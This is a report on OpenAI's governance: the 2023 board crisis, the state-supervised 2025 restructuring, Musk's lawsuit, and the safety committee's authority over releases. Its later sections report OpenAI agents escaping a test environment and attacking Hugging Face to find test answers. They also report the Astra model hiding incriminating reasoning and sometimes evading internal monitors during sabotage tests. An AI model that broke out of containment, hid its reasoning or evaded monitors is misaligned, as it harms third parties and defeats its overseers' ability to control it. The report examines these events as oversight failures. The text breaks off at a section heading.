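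Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. AI researchers who quit together normally need months to raise money and find computing power. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's computing power, had access to its technology, and was ready to pay the staff. Nadella testified that even if OpenAI collapsed, the technology would not disappear and Microsoft would still have "agency". He denied demanding Altman's return and said he was trying to stabilize the company while preparing for the worst. But the job offers put pressure on the board whether or not he meant them to. Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had rejected an arrangement proposed by D'Angelo and needed to start preparing a "plan b".

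Employees also had money at stake. Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from them at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Those who expected to sell a lot of stock had a strong reason to want Altman back. It is impossible to tell how many signed for that reason. Others were loyal to Altman, angry about how the board had acted, or afraid of being among the few who had not signed. Sutskever, who had far more to lose than most, testified that he had not been worried about his equity and had signed to keep the company from being destroyed.

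The directors gave these people little reason to support them. Nadella testified that he never got a specific explanation beyond the public statement, according to GeekWire. Murati also pressed for a fuller justification, although she had supplied much of the evidence herself. She texted Altman that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons". According to Field, Toner said Murati was waiting to see "which way the wind would blow". Toner testified that Murati would stay on as interim chief executive only if the board could legitimize its decision, and that Murati did not see that her own support would have legitimized it.

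The directors had appointed Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend their decision to dismiss Altman. She did not tell her staff about her part in it. By Sunday night she was texting Altman that she hoped Nadella could "help undo this", and their messages indicate that she had rehired Altman as an employee before the board replaced her.

The directors also lost an argument with the company's senior managers, who told them that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that this would go against its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. This was defensible, because the directors owed their duty to humanity, which could be better off without an AI company that was dangerous enough. Sutskever accepted that there might be extreme cases. But the board had not told the staff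 about any such danger, and it was asking them to risk their jobs over a problem it would not describe.

### Bad directors or a bad structure

The simplest defense of the structure is that these directors used it badly. WilmerHale found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without warning important partners and without letting Altman respond. They had not expected their decision to destabilize the company. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Although he had worked with the employees for years, he wrongly expected that they would not "feel strongly either way".

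A more experienced board could have hired lawyers to check the memo, suspended Altman while they worked, and published a few well-supported examples. It could also have found an interim chief executive who would defend the decision in public. With those preparations, the directors might well have kept more of the staff and kept Altman out.

Taking longer to prepare, however, risked losing the majority needed to dismiss Altman. Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had thought it unfeasible until a series of departures left a board in which most members were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought this close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If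 she had left and a friend of Altman's had taken her seat, the dismissal would have had three votes out of six and failed. Altman would almost certainly have learned of an investigation with dozens of interviews, and he could have used the time to look for another vote. The board therefore had a reason to hurry, because a majority of directors could remove a colleague.

Better directors would have faced the same staff and the same partner, Microsoft. California law makes it nearly impossible to stop employees from joining a competitor, so no clause in the nonprofit's bylaws could have kept them. The nonprofit might have negotiated a contract that left OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computers, but it had created the capped-profit company because it needed the kind of investment Microsoft provided. The nonprofit's control over who ran OpenAI also gave it no control over whether the share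 sale went ahead.

The directors probably lost so quickly and completely because of their own mistakes, but the structure made it possible for them to lose to people who had no vote.

### The chief executive and the investors

The episode was a fairly mild test of the board's ability to restrain a leader. The directors accused Altman of a lack of candor, and nobody alleged a power grab. A clear attempt to seize control might have turned the staff against him, although an executive making such an attempt would also have had more reason to hide the evidence.

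The board relied on insiders for information. Toner testified that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision, and that his and Murati's concerns had materially added to the directors' own. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Both then signed the letter calling for Altman's return. Senior employees are often the only people who can tell a board what its chief executive is doing, but they also have the most to lose if the company collapses.

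The directors did secure some lasting restraint in the settlement. Altman stayed off the board for more than three months and submitted to an investigation. In March 2024 the new board cleared him, returned him to his seat and elected three more directors. It also tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline, which might have helped the old board gather evidence from more than two executives.

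However, Altman and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, both helped choose the directors who would oversee him and the investigation into his conduct. On November 21, while negotiating his return, Altman exchanged texts with Nadella and other Microsoft executives about possible directors. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board the following March. Altman proposed the final trio of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, and asked the Microsoft executives whether they could "live with it". He plainly disliked having to accept Summers, and Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his suggestions.

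The crisis is weaker evidence about commercial pressure, because the directors were not trying to hold back a model and no investor had asked them to approve one. It therefore does not establish whether a nonprofit board could make investors accept a costly delay.

The testimony about earlier events is more useful on that point. A board cannot delay a product if it first hears of the launch on Twitter, and a joint safety committee has little authority if the commercial partner can run a test without its approval. In a list of complaints from September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, Murati wrote that the company's most-cited goal was $100 million in revenue, and that Altman's position was that it did not matter how the company reached it. She testified that her concerns were entirely about management, but her complaint suggests that some of the commercial pressure came from Altman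 himself.

Investors had a financial reason to support Altman during the crisis. Shareholders normally have good reason to support removing an executive whose misconduct costs them money. At OpenAI the dismissal itself threatened their investment, so they tried to reverse it without waiting to learn whether the charges were true. Investors could not vote on the nonprofit's directors, but they found other ways to press for a new board. In 2026 Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why none of the directors Nadella had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he had not thought safety was the problem, and that the board needed enough maturity to make sure OpenAI did not "blow up".

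## How state attorneys general changed OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024, a year after the board crisis, OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI until it dropped that part of the plan.

### Why a state can act for a charity's beneficiaries

A charity's beneficiaries usually cannot sue its directors, partly because there may be millions of them and none is entitled to any particular benefit. American states therefore let the attorney general act for them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Attorney General Kathy Jennings represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, and OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity".

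California has a similar power, although the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. State law makes Attorney General Rob Bonta mainly responsible for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. According to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, this responsibility covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

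Either attorney general could ask a court to intervene if the OpenAI nonprofit went against its mission, or accepted too little money, in giving up its control of the business or its right to profits above the investors' caps. OpenAI therefore needed to know that neither would sue. It also had little time to fight a lawsuit. Florida alleges that SoftBank set a deadline of early 2026 for lifting the profit caps. If it did, a lawsuit that lasted past the deadline could have cost OpenAI $20 billion of investment, even if OpenAI eventually won.

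Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news of the planned conversion, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. Bonta's investigation lasted about a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

### The plan to end nonprofit control

Under the December 2024 plan, OpenAI's business would have become an ordinary PBC in charge of its own operations. The nonprofit would have hired staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. It would have owned shares in the business but had no more power over it than other minority shareholders, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025). It could not have dismissed a chief executive or stopped a release. Press reports valued its shares at about $30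 billion, or 9 to 19 percent of OpenAI, depending on the valuation used.

Critics campaigned against the plan in the spring of 2025 with different goals. Not For Private Gain wanted the nonprofit to keep control. On April 9, a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta, seeking to have OpenAI's charitable assets go to independent nonprofits (San Francisco Foundation, *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*). That would have protected the assets from OpenAI's managers but given no one outside the company power over its models.

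On May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all, with the new PBC beneath it. It also said it would remove the caps on investors' profits. Ten days later, OpenAI told Bonta in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus.

The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. That is probably the main explanation, since they were the ones who could sue. But OpenAI's leaders may also have had their own reason to keep the nonprofit in charge. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering giving the nonprofit special voting rights to fend off a hostile takeover by Elon Musk, as Not For Private Gain notes. Companies often use such rights to protect their founders' power. These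 rights can let a charity restrain a company, but they can also let the people running it keep out a buyer.

### What each side received

On October 28, 2025, both attorneys general announced they would not object to a revised plan, and OpenAI completed the restructuring that day. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The comparison below draws mainly on the analysis by Not For Private Gain.

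| | Old structure (2019–2025) | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority of the mission | Above profit in all decisions | At most, one interest to balance against profit | Above profit on safety and security; otherwise balanced against it |
| Power over directors | The nonprofit's board controlled the business and chose its own members | The nonprofit would have had a minority shareholder's vote | The Foundation alone appoints directors; the Foundation or two-thirds of shareholders can remove them |
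| Cap on profits | Yes, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Not mentioned; OpenAI confirmed in May 2025 that it would end | None |
| State oversight | Of the whole business, through the nonprofit | Of the nonprofit's charitable work only | Of how the Foundation uses its powers, and of OpenAI's commitments to the states |

Microsoft received about 27 percent of the business, worth $135 billion, slightly more than the Foundation's 26 percent. The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares that would be.

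Trading away the caps benefits the Foundation if OpenAI has ordinary commercial success, but not in the extreme case for which OpenAI created them. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of the caps, so this example assumes they would have stopped private payouts once the company had produced $2 trillion. If OpenAI eventually produces $1 trillion, the nonprofit would receive $20 billion from its old stake of about 2 percent and $260 billion under the new terms. If OpenAI produces $5 trillion, the nonprofit would receive about $3 trillion under the old terms and $1.3 trillion under the new ones, plus whatever the warrant adds.

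The new terms also give the Foundation a reason to want a higher share price. OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, presented this as an advantage, saying that the more the company succeeds, the more money the nonprofit will have for philanthropy. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could lead the Foundation to favor speed when caution would be better for the public. The directors would not receive the money, but they could easily persuade themselves that a richer charity does more good.

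The nonprofit also lost a power over Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology previously excluded AGI, so the nonprofit's board could have cut off OpenAI's largest investor from its most valuable technology by declaring that the company had reached AGI. Now an independent panel must verify any such declaration, and Microsoft keeps access to OpenAI's models through 2032 even if they count as AGI, as Fortune reported. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing, and OpenAI became freer to raise capital. The California agreement does not replace the power the nonprofit lost.

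### Appointing and removing directors

California put its conditions into a signed agreement, and Delaware attached very similar ones to its Statement of No Objection. The most basic condition concerns OpenAI's Class N shares, which only the Foundation holds. These shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint directors of the business and the power to remove them. Only that board can decide to give up the shares.

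Other shareholders can also remove directors. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's charter allows this with two-thirds of the shareholders' votes, but the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the board within twelve months, or three directors on a nine-member board. The Foundation would then choose the replacements.

The Foundation's 26 percent stake is too small to block a removal on its own. If every share has one vote, the other shareholders have 74 percent of the votes, and about nine-tenths of those would have to go against the Foundation to reach two-thirds of the total. They would need Microsoft's votes, because the remaining shareholders hold only 47 percent. The Foundation's position will weaken as OpenAI issues new shares. If its stake fell to 15 percent, its opponents would need only about 78 percent of the other votes.

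Investors had no such power in 2023. It could be useful if the Foundation's directors were protecting a dangerous chief executive, but the limit of one-third a year makes it slow. Investors could also use it to punish directors for a costly delay. Even if investors never did, directors who wanted to keep their seats would have some reason to avoid annoying Microsoft.

Several other clauses protect the Foundation's control of the business. The business needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, to sell itself or a material part of its assets, or to weaken the rights of OpenAI's Class N shares. It also generally needs approval to create new shares that can vote for directors. These clauses block the easiest way to get around a special class of shares, which is to change the charter that created it.

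### Which decisions the mission governs

OpenAI's charter requires directors of the business to consider only the mission when deciding "safety and security issues", not shareholders' financial interests "or any other interest". The public benefit corporation statute alone would not require this.

In the earlier example of a six-month delay, an ordinary PBC board could reasonably refuse to wait. OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the shareholders' $3 billion in lost profit and the $500 million in expected damage that the company itself would have paid. They could count the $4 billion that the delay would cost customers, but only as part of the benefit to humanity. The delay would prevent $4.5 billion in harm to other people, so its benefits would exceed its costs by $500 million. The directors could still approve the release if they doubted the estimates or sincerely thought that humanity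 needed the model now.

The agreement does not define a safety or security issue, except to include everything the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee does in that role. The committee can halt a release. Decisions that affect safety indirectly are harder to classify. If the business signs contracts for data centers that it can pay for only by releasing models quickly, its directors might treat that as a purely financial matter, even though the company may be unable to afford a delay by the time a model is ready.

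Outside safety and security, the ordinary three-way balance applies, so directors may consider profit when they set prices, choose products, pay executives or decide how to sell AGI. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, where a company's commercial interests can also conflict with its mission. A company could follow the safety clause in its own releases while spending heavily to defeat a law that would require similar caution from everyone.

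The Foundation's directors, by contrast, owe their duty to the mission in everything they do for the Foundation. They have to ask what serves the mission when they appoint a director of the business or vote on its sale, but the mission does not govern most of what the business's board decides.

The states also required the business to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its certificate of incorporation. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the document "one of the key concessions". But because the promise is not in the certificate, Not For Private Gain argues that it does not legally bind the business. Keeping the promise would also be extraordinarily expensive, and OpenAI's own leaders would have to recognize that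 another project had come that close.

### Notice, meetings and reports

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control of the business, a change to its mission, a material reduction in the rights of OpenAI's Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The notice is valid only if it includes all material facts. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense.

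This gives the state time to go to court but no veto. Three weeks is short for a transaction worth hundreds of billions of dollars, although the state can prepare in advance if it has followed the company closely. To help the state follow the company, members of a committee of the Foundation's board must be available to meet the attorney general's staff twice a year, and senior people from the business once a quarter. OpenAI must provide "timely information" for these meetings. The business must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which the PBC statute does not require.

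The Superior Court in San Francisco handles disputes, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the attorney general's written consent. Bonta's promise not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information. If OpenAI had withheld something important, he could argue that the promise no longer held.

The conditions address commercial pressure much more directly than a power grab. No clause in the California Attorney General's agreement deals with the chief executive's authority. The business does not have to tell the state if it dismisses a chief executive, or if a leader gets private access to its strongest models. A majority of the business's directors must be independent of its management, which should help against an overreaching leader, but the board itself decides whether a director's outside interests compromise their independence.

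### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

Robert Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, called the nonprofit's control "illusory," saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports that he compared the Foundation to a corporate foundation that would serve the company's interests. Weissman's claim about the lack of evidence leaves out the board's 2023 dismissal of Sam Altman, although that decision was soon reversed.

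Not For Private Gain makes the argument more precisely. Almost all the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so they appoint and supervise themselves. If they are loyal mainly to the business, the power to appoint directors does nothing for the mission and mostly protects them from large shareholders such as Microsoft, which would weaken the investors' check on OpenAI's leaders without replacing it. The states required yearly training for directors who serve on both boards. The business's compliance officer and outside lawyers provide it, so the company that the Foundation is supposed to control helps teach the Foundation's directors their duties.

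The attorneys general responded that they would enforce the duties themselves. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI, and Jennings said that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". In principle, either could sue if the Foundation's directors failed to remove members of the business's board who were undermining the mission, or allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. They would still have to prove a breach of duty, and judges would probably be reluctant to second-guess directors who had followed a careful process.

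Bonta's interests also differ somewhat from humanity's, because an official who wants a large employer to stay in his state has some reason not to push it too hard. The agreement opens with OpenAI's commitment to keep its headquarters in California, and its preamble mentions thousands of jobs and over a billion dollars a year in benefits to the state's economy. Bonta listed the headquarters commitment among the concessions he had won.

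Critics who had opposed OpenAI for months thought the states had achieved a lot. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and called the result a substantial improvement on the original plan, though still contrary to the charitable mission. The nonprofit lost the legal authority it had held over most of the business, but it kept the powers that matter most for safety, which the December 2024 plan would have removed. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era*, written by a freelance journalist, emphasizes the loss of the profit caps, which the states allowed.

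### How Musk's lawsuit ended

Musk, a founder and donor who also owned a competitor, had tried to stop the restructuring in court. In March 2025 federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block it while the case continued but offered an early trial. Musk asked California to join the suit, but Bonta's office declined because it did not see how the case served the public interest (Mathew, *California attorney general declines to join Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2025). A year later OpenAI asked California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026).

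The trial took place in Oakland in spring 2026. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million, claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. He wanted the court to return OpenAI to nonprofit status and remove both men from their positions, according to DW. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI's business to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, Daily Journal reported.

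On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Fortune (2026) reported that the time limit was three years. The jury's finding was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and dismissed the case, according to Michigan Public (2026). The jurors did not decide whether anyone had broken a charitable trust. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* notes that they also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped. Musk announced an appeal, The Decoder (2026) reported.

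OpenAI won Musk's lawsuit without a ruling that the restructuring was proper. The finding that he sued too late also leaves open whether a state could still sue.

### What the states have done since

During the trial, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of labor, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta to reopen the agreement. It pointed to Altman's text messages with Microsoft executives about possible directors as a sign that the board might not be independent. The coalition wanted an outside valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of the Foundation's governance, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Coalition members also suspected that OpenAI had withheld important facts from Bonta in 2025.

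Later in May, the coalition complained about OpenAI's contract to buy computing equipment from the chip company Cerebras. Cerebras' website listed Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo, who was still an OpenAI director, as investors. Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reported that the coalition called this self-dealing and asked Bonta to investigate whether OpenAI had followed California's rules for approving such transactions. An investment alone does not prove that anyone acted improperly, but charity law is supposed to catch this kind of conflict.

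The states have since put much more pressure on OpenAI, mostly over harm to the public. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general were investigating user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). In July, OpenAI's experimental AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A coalition of 15 states demanded answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California opened an investigation in September and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). On November 2, a year after Jennings had approved the restructuring, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported that Delaware had served one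 too.

Attorneys general also have to win elections, which gives AI companies a way to influence them. *AI money floods into Delaware's race for AG* (Baker, 2026) reports that a new political group with links to the AI industry paid for a wave of advertisements before Delaware's Democratic primary for attorney general in September 2026. The agreements with OpenAI may last for decades, and future attorneys general may be less interested in enforcing them.

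On November 16, California sued the Foundation and the business. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not on the charity law behind the 2025 agreement. This case may be easier to prove because the state does not have to show that the Foundation's directors betrayed the mission. Neither California nor Delaware is known to have sued to enforce the restructuring agreements.

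The lawsuit raises doubts about how effective the agreement's information clauses are. California was entitled to quarterly meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations, yet it still had to issue subpoenas. According to the state, OpenAI answered them with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) says that OpenAI had been asked to respond to these allegations but had not yet done so.

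## The OpenAI committee that can halt a model release

The states' agreements with OpenAI also protect the power of the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, to halt a model release. Under the October 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, the committee can require safeguards, which may include halting a release even if the relevant risk thresholds would allow it. In OpenAI's published procedure, however, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and the committee has to step in if it disagrees.

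### From test results to a launch

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the procedure for handling risks of "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. In cybersecurity, for example, a model reaches the High threshold if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

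A new model goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests first, for example by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how it could still cause severe harm, how well the protections work and how much risk remains.
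4. The group recommends a launch, asks for more evidence, or recommends stronger safeguards or a more limited launch.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk.
6. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. The board can reverse it.

Stokel-Walker reported in November 2026 that Altman or his delegate still made the final decision. OpenAI's leaders appoint the advisory group's members and chair, and can decide without the group because the framework expressly denies it the ability to "filibuster". If the group advised against a launch and Altman went ahead, only the committee or the board could stop him. The framework provides for the committee to have "visibility into processes" but does not require anyone to tell it about such a disagreement.

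OpenAI may also lower its safeguards in an area if a rival releases a model with High or Critical abilities there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The rule is sensible if the rival's model has already made the danger unavoidable, but it also lets competitive pressure influence the safety rules. A launch under lowered safeguards would comply with the framework, but the committee could still halt it.

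It is less clear whether OpenAI needs the committee's approval before a launch, which determines whether a launch can go ahead if the committee does nothing. The agreement with California promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This suggests that approval is required, as does the Delaware Department of Justice's description of the committee as "a critical decision maker". But the agreement also describes this right as consistent with earlier practice, and in the framework the committee only reviews decisions. A contract between the Foundation and the business should settle the point. OpenAI had to give that contract to California's attorney general, but the agreement does not require OpenAI to publish it.

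### What the committee is told

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend every meeting of the business's board and its committees. He receives everything the business's directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given about AI safety and security. The committee can require reports from OpenAI's leaders. The directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that they had not heard about important launches and safety reviews, and these rights would have helped them learn about both.

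Most of this information still comes from the people the committee oversees. If managers keep a problem from the business's board, Kolter does not automatically hear of it either, and he can ask for a report only if he suspects a problem. Employees can raise concerns about breaches of the framework under a company policy, and OpenAI promises to investigate, but the framework does not give employees a way to contact the committee directly.

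The agreement does not give the committee its own staff or budget. The business must provide the Foundation, free of charge, with the employees, research and models it reasonably needs, and the Foundation's board makes the final decision if the two disagree. The committee could therefore probably get the model and engineers it needed to repeat a safety test. But those engineers would normally go back to working for Altman afterward, which might make some of them reluctant to contradict the company's results.

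### Training, internal use and misuse from the top

The Foundation's board gave the committee its current authority in a September 15, 2024 resolution, which covers "model development and deployment". Development includes training, so the committee can at least oversee training. Whether it can stop a training run is less certain, because the agreement mentions halting a release but not training. The committee could argue that a pause is a safeguard, or that its approval right covers the decision to continue.

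The framework applies to some models that OpenAI uses only internally, such as AI agents much more capable than earlier ones. A model at the High level in cybersecurity needs protections against its own misbehavior before large-scale internal use, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, welcomes the attention to internal use but objects that OpenAI did not specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

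Misuse by the company's own leaders gets much less attention. For Critical models, the framework does mention malicious people inside the company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and European law, adds employee screening, monitoring for unusual activity, and approval by several people as a control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. These measures would make it harder for an ordinary employee to steal or misuse a model, but would do less to stop a chief executive with authority over the people running them.

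If a chief executive had engineers set up the company's strongest model for private use without monitoring, the committee would have no release to halt. It could reasonably claim that this was a safety and security matter and therefore needed its approval, but only if someone told it about the arrangement.

### Who sits on it

When the committee was formed in May 2024, Altman was a member and it could only make recommendations. OpenAI (2024) gave it 90 days to make them to the full board, whose chair, Bret Taylor, also chaired the committee. In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and it gained the authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches, as Morris (2024) reported in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*. Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. The other members OpenAI announced included Adam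 D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general.

Kolter cannot sit on the business's board while he chairs the committee. He therefore owes his duty as a director only to the Foundation, and never has to approve a revenue plan that depends on a model he must judge. He can watch the business's board make decisions but has no vote, so he has to use the committee's powers to stop one he thinks is dangerous.

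Most of his colleagues on the Foundation's board lack that separation. There seems to be no exact public count of directors who sat on both boards in late 2026, but Taylor chairs both, and Stokel-Walker names only Kolter and Paul Christiano as having separate positions. The states required only two such directors by late October 2026, including the committee's chair.

Overlap matters to the committee even if its members are independent, because the Foundation's board decides who sits on it. Under the California agreement, the Foundation must notify the attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority, but it does not need the state's consent. The board can replace the committee's members without giving notice. A board annoyed by a costly delay could therefore keep the committee's powers as they are and appoint people less likely to use them.

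On September 9, 2026, Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee and became a non-voting observer on the business's board, according to the Foundation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) described him as joining both boards, but the Foundation says he can vote on only its own. He led OpenAI's research on alignment, roughly making AI systems do what people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He then founded the Alignment Research Center and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. He kept his government position, where he will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

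The appointment came seven weeks before the states' deadline for a second separate director. It clearly fits Delaware's wording, but California's agreement refers to "at least one current" director of the Foundation, which would exclude Christiano if "current" means already on the board in October 2025. Neither state is known to have objected.

In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano gave subjective estimates of the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI: 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three. He thought that neither the industry nor OpenAI was on track to make the risk acceptable, but he joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce it considerably "if OpenAI rises to the occasion". He wanted developers to strengthen their safeguards, share evidence about the risks and slow down when necessary.

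A management that wanted a compliant committee would be very unlikely to choose him. But he is only one member, and in his statement he commits to helping with oversight without saying when he would vote to stop a launch or resign.

### The July intrusion

The committee's powers were severely tested in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California said the intrusion involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for answers to a cybersecurity test and found that they had accessed five customer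 datasets.

Fortune (2026) reported that one of the models involved in the attack was GPT-5.6 Sol. Another was an unreleased model that OpenAI has not named and has since deactivated. A power to halt releases could not have kept that model out of the attack, because it had not been released. OpenAI later estimated that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident, so its internal tests apparently ran with weaker safeguards than those products had.

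After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks. It kept certain large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, on hold for longer. It restarted the largest on August 28 under new security requirements. It also began writing a new version of the Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

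These pauses must have been expensive, and they show that someone at OpenAI was willing to stop training. *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's account of the pauses, attributes the decisions to "we" without identifying who ordered them, and it does not mention the committee. The committee may have demanded the pauses, approved them or only heard about them afterward.

### The launch of Astra

Astra was OpenAI's next major model and had not been involved in the attack. On August 6 the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) and paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to get that rating, and judged the safeguards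 sufficient. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard. It had not written that standard in 2025, and expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On September 1 it described Astra's safeguards in a blog post that did not mention a finished update. OpenAI can argue that those safeguards were the missing standard and that it had slowed development in the meantime. A critic could answer that the company wrote the standard for a model it already had and was about to sell.

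The evidence about Astra was mixed, and sensible directors could have disagreed about the launch. OpenAI built a test around the July attack, giving models very hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding systems instead. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the launch, acknowledged that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When testers told it to carry out certain sabotage tasks, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors.

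The framework gave the final decision to Altman or his delegate, but OpenAI did not say who made it. Its posts of August 7, September 1 and September 3 also did not mention the committee. For o1, a much less dangerous model from September 2024, OpenAI had reported that the committee reviewed the launch criteria and the test results. The committee may well have done the same for Astra. If so, OpenAI's launch posts left out the only review that did not come from its own management.

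### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

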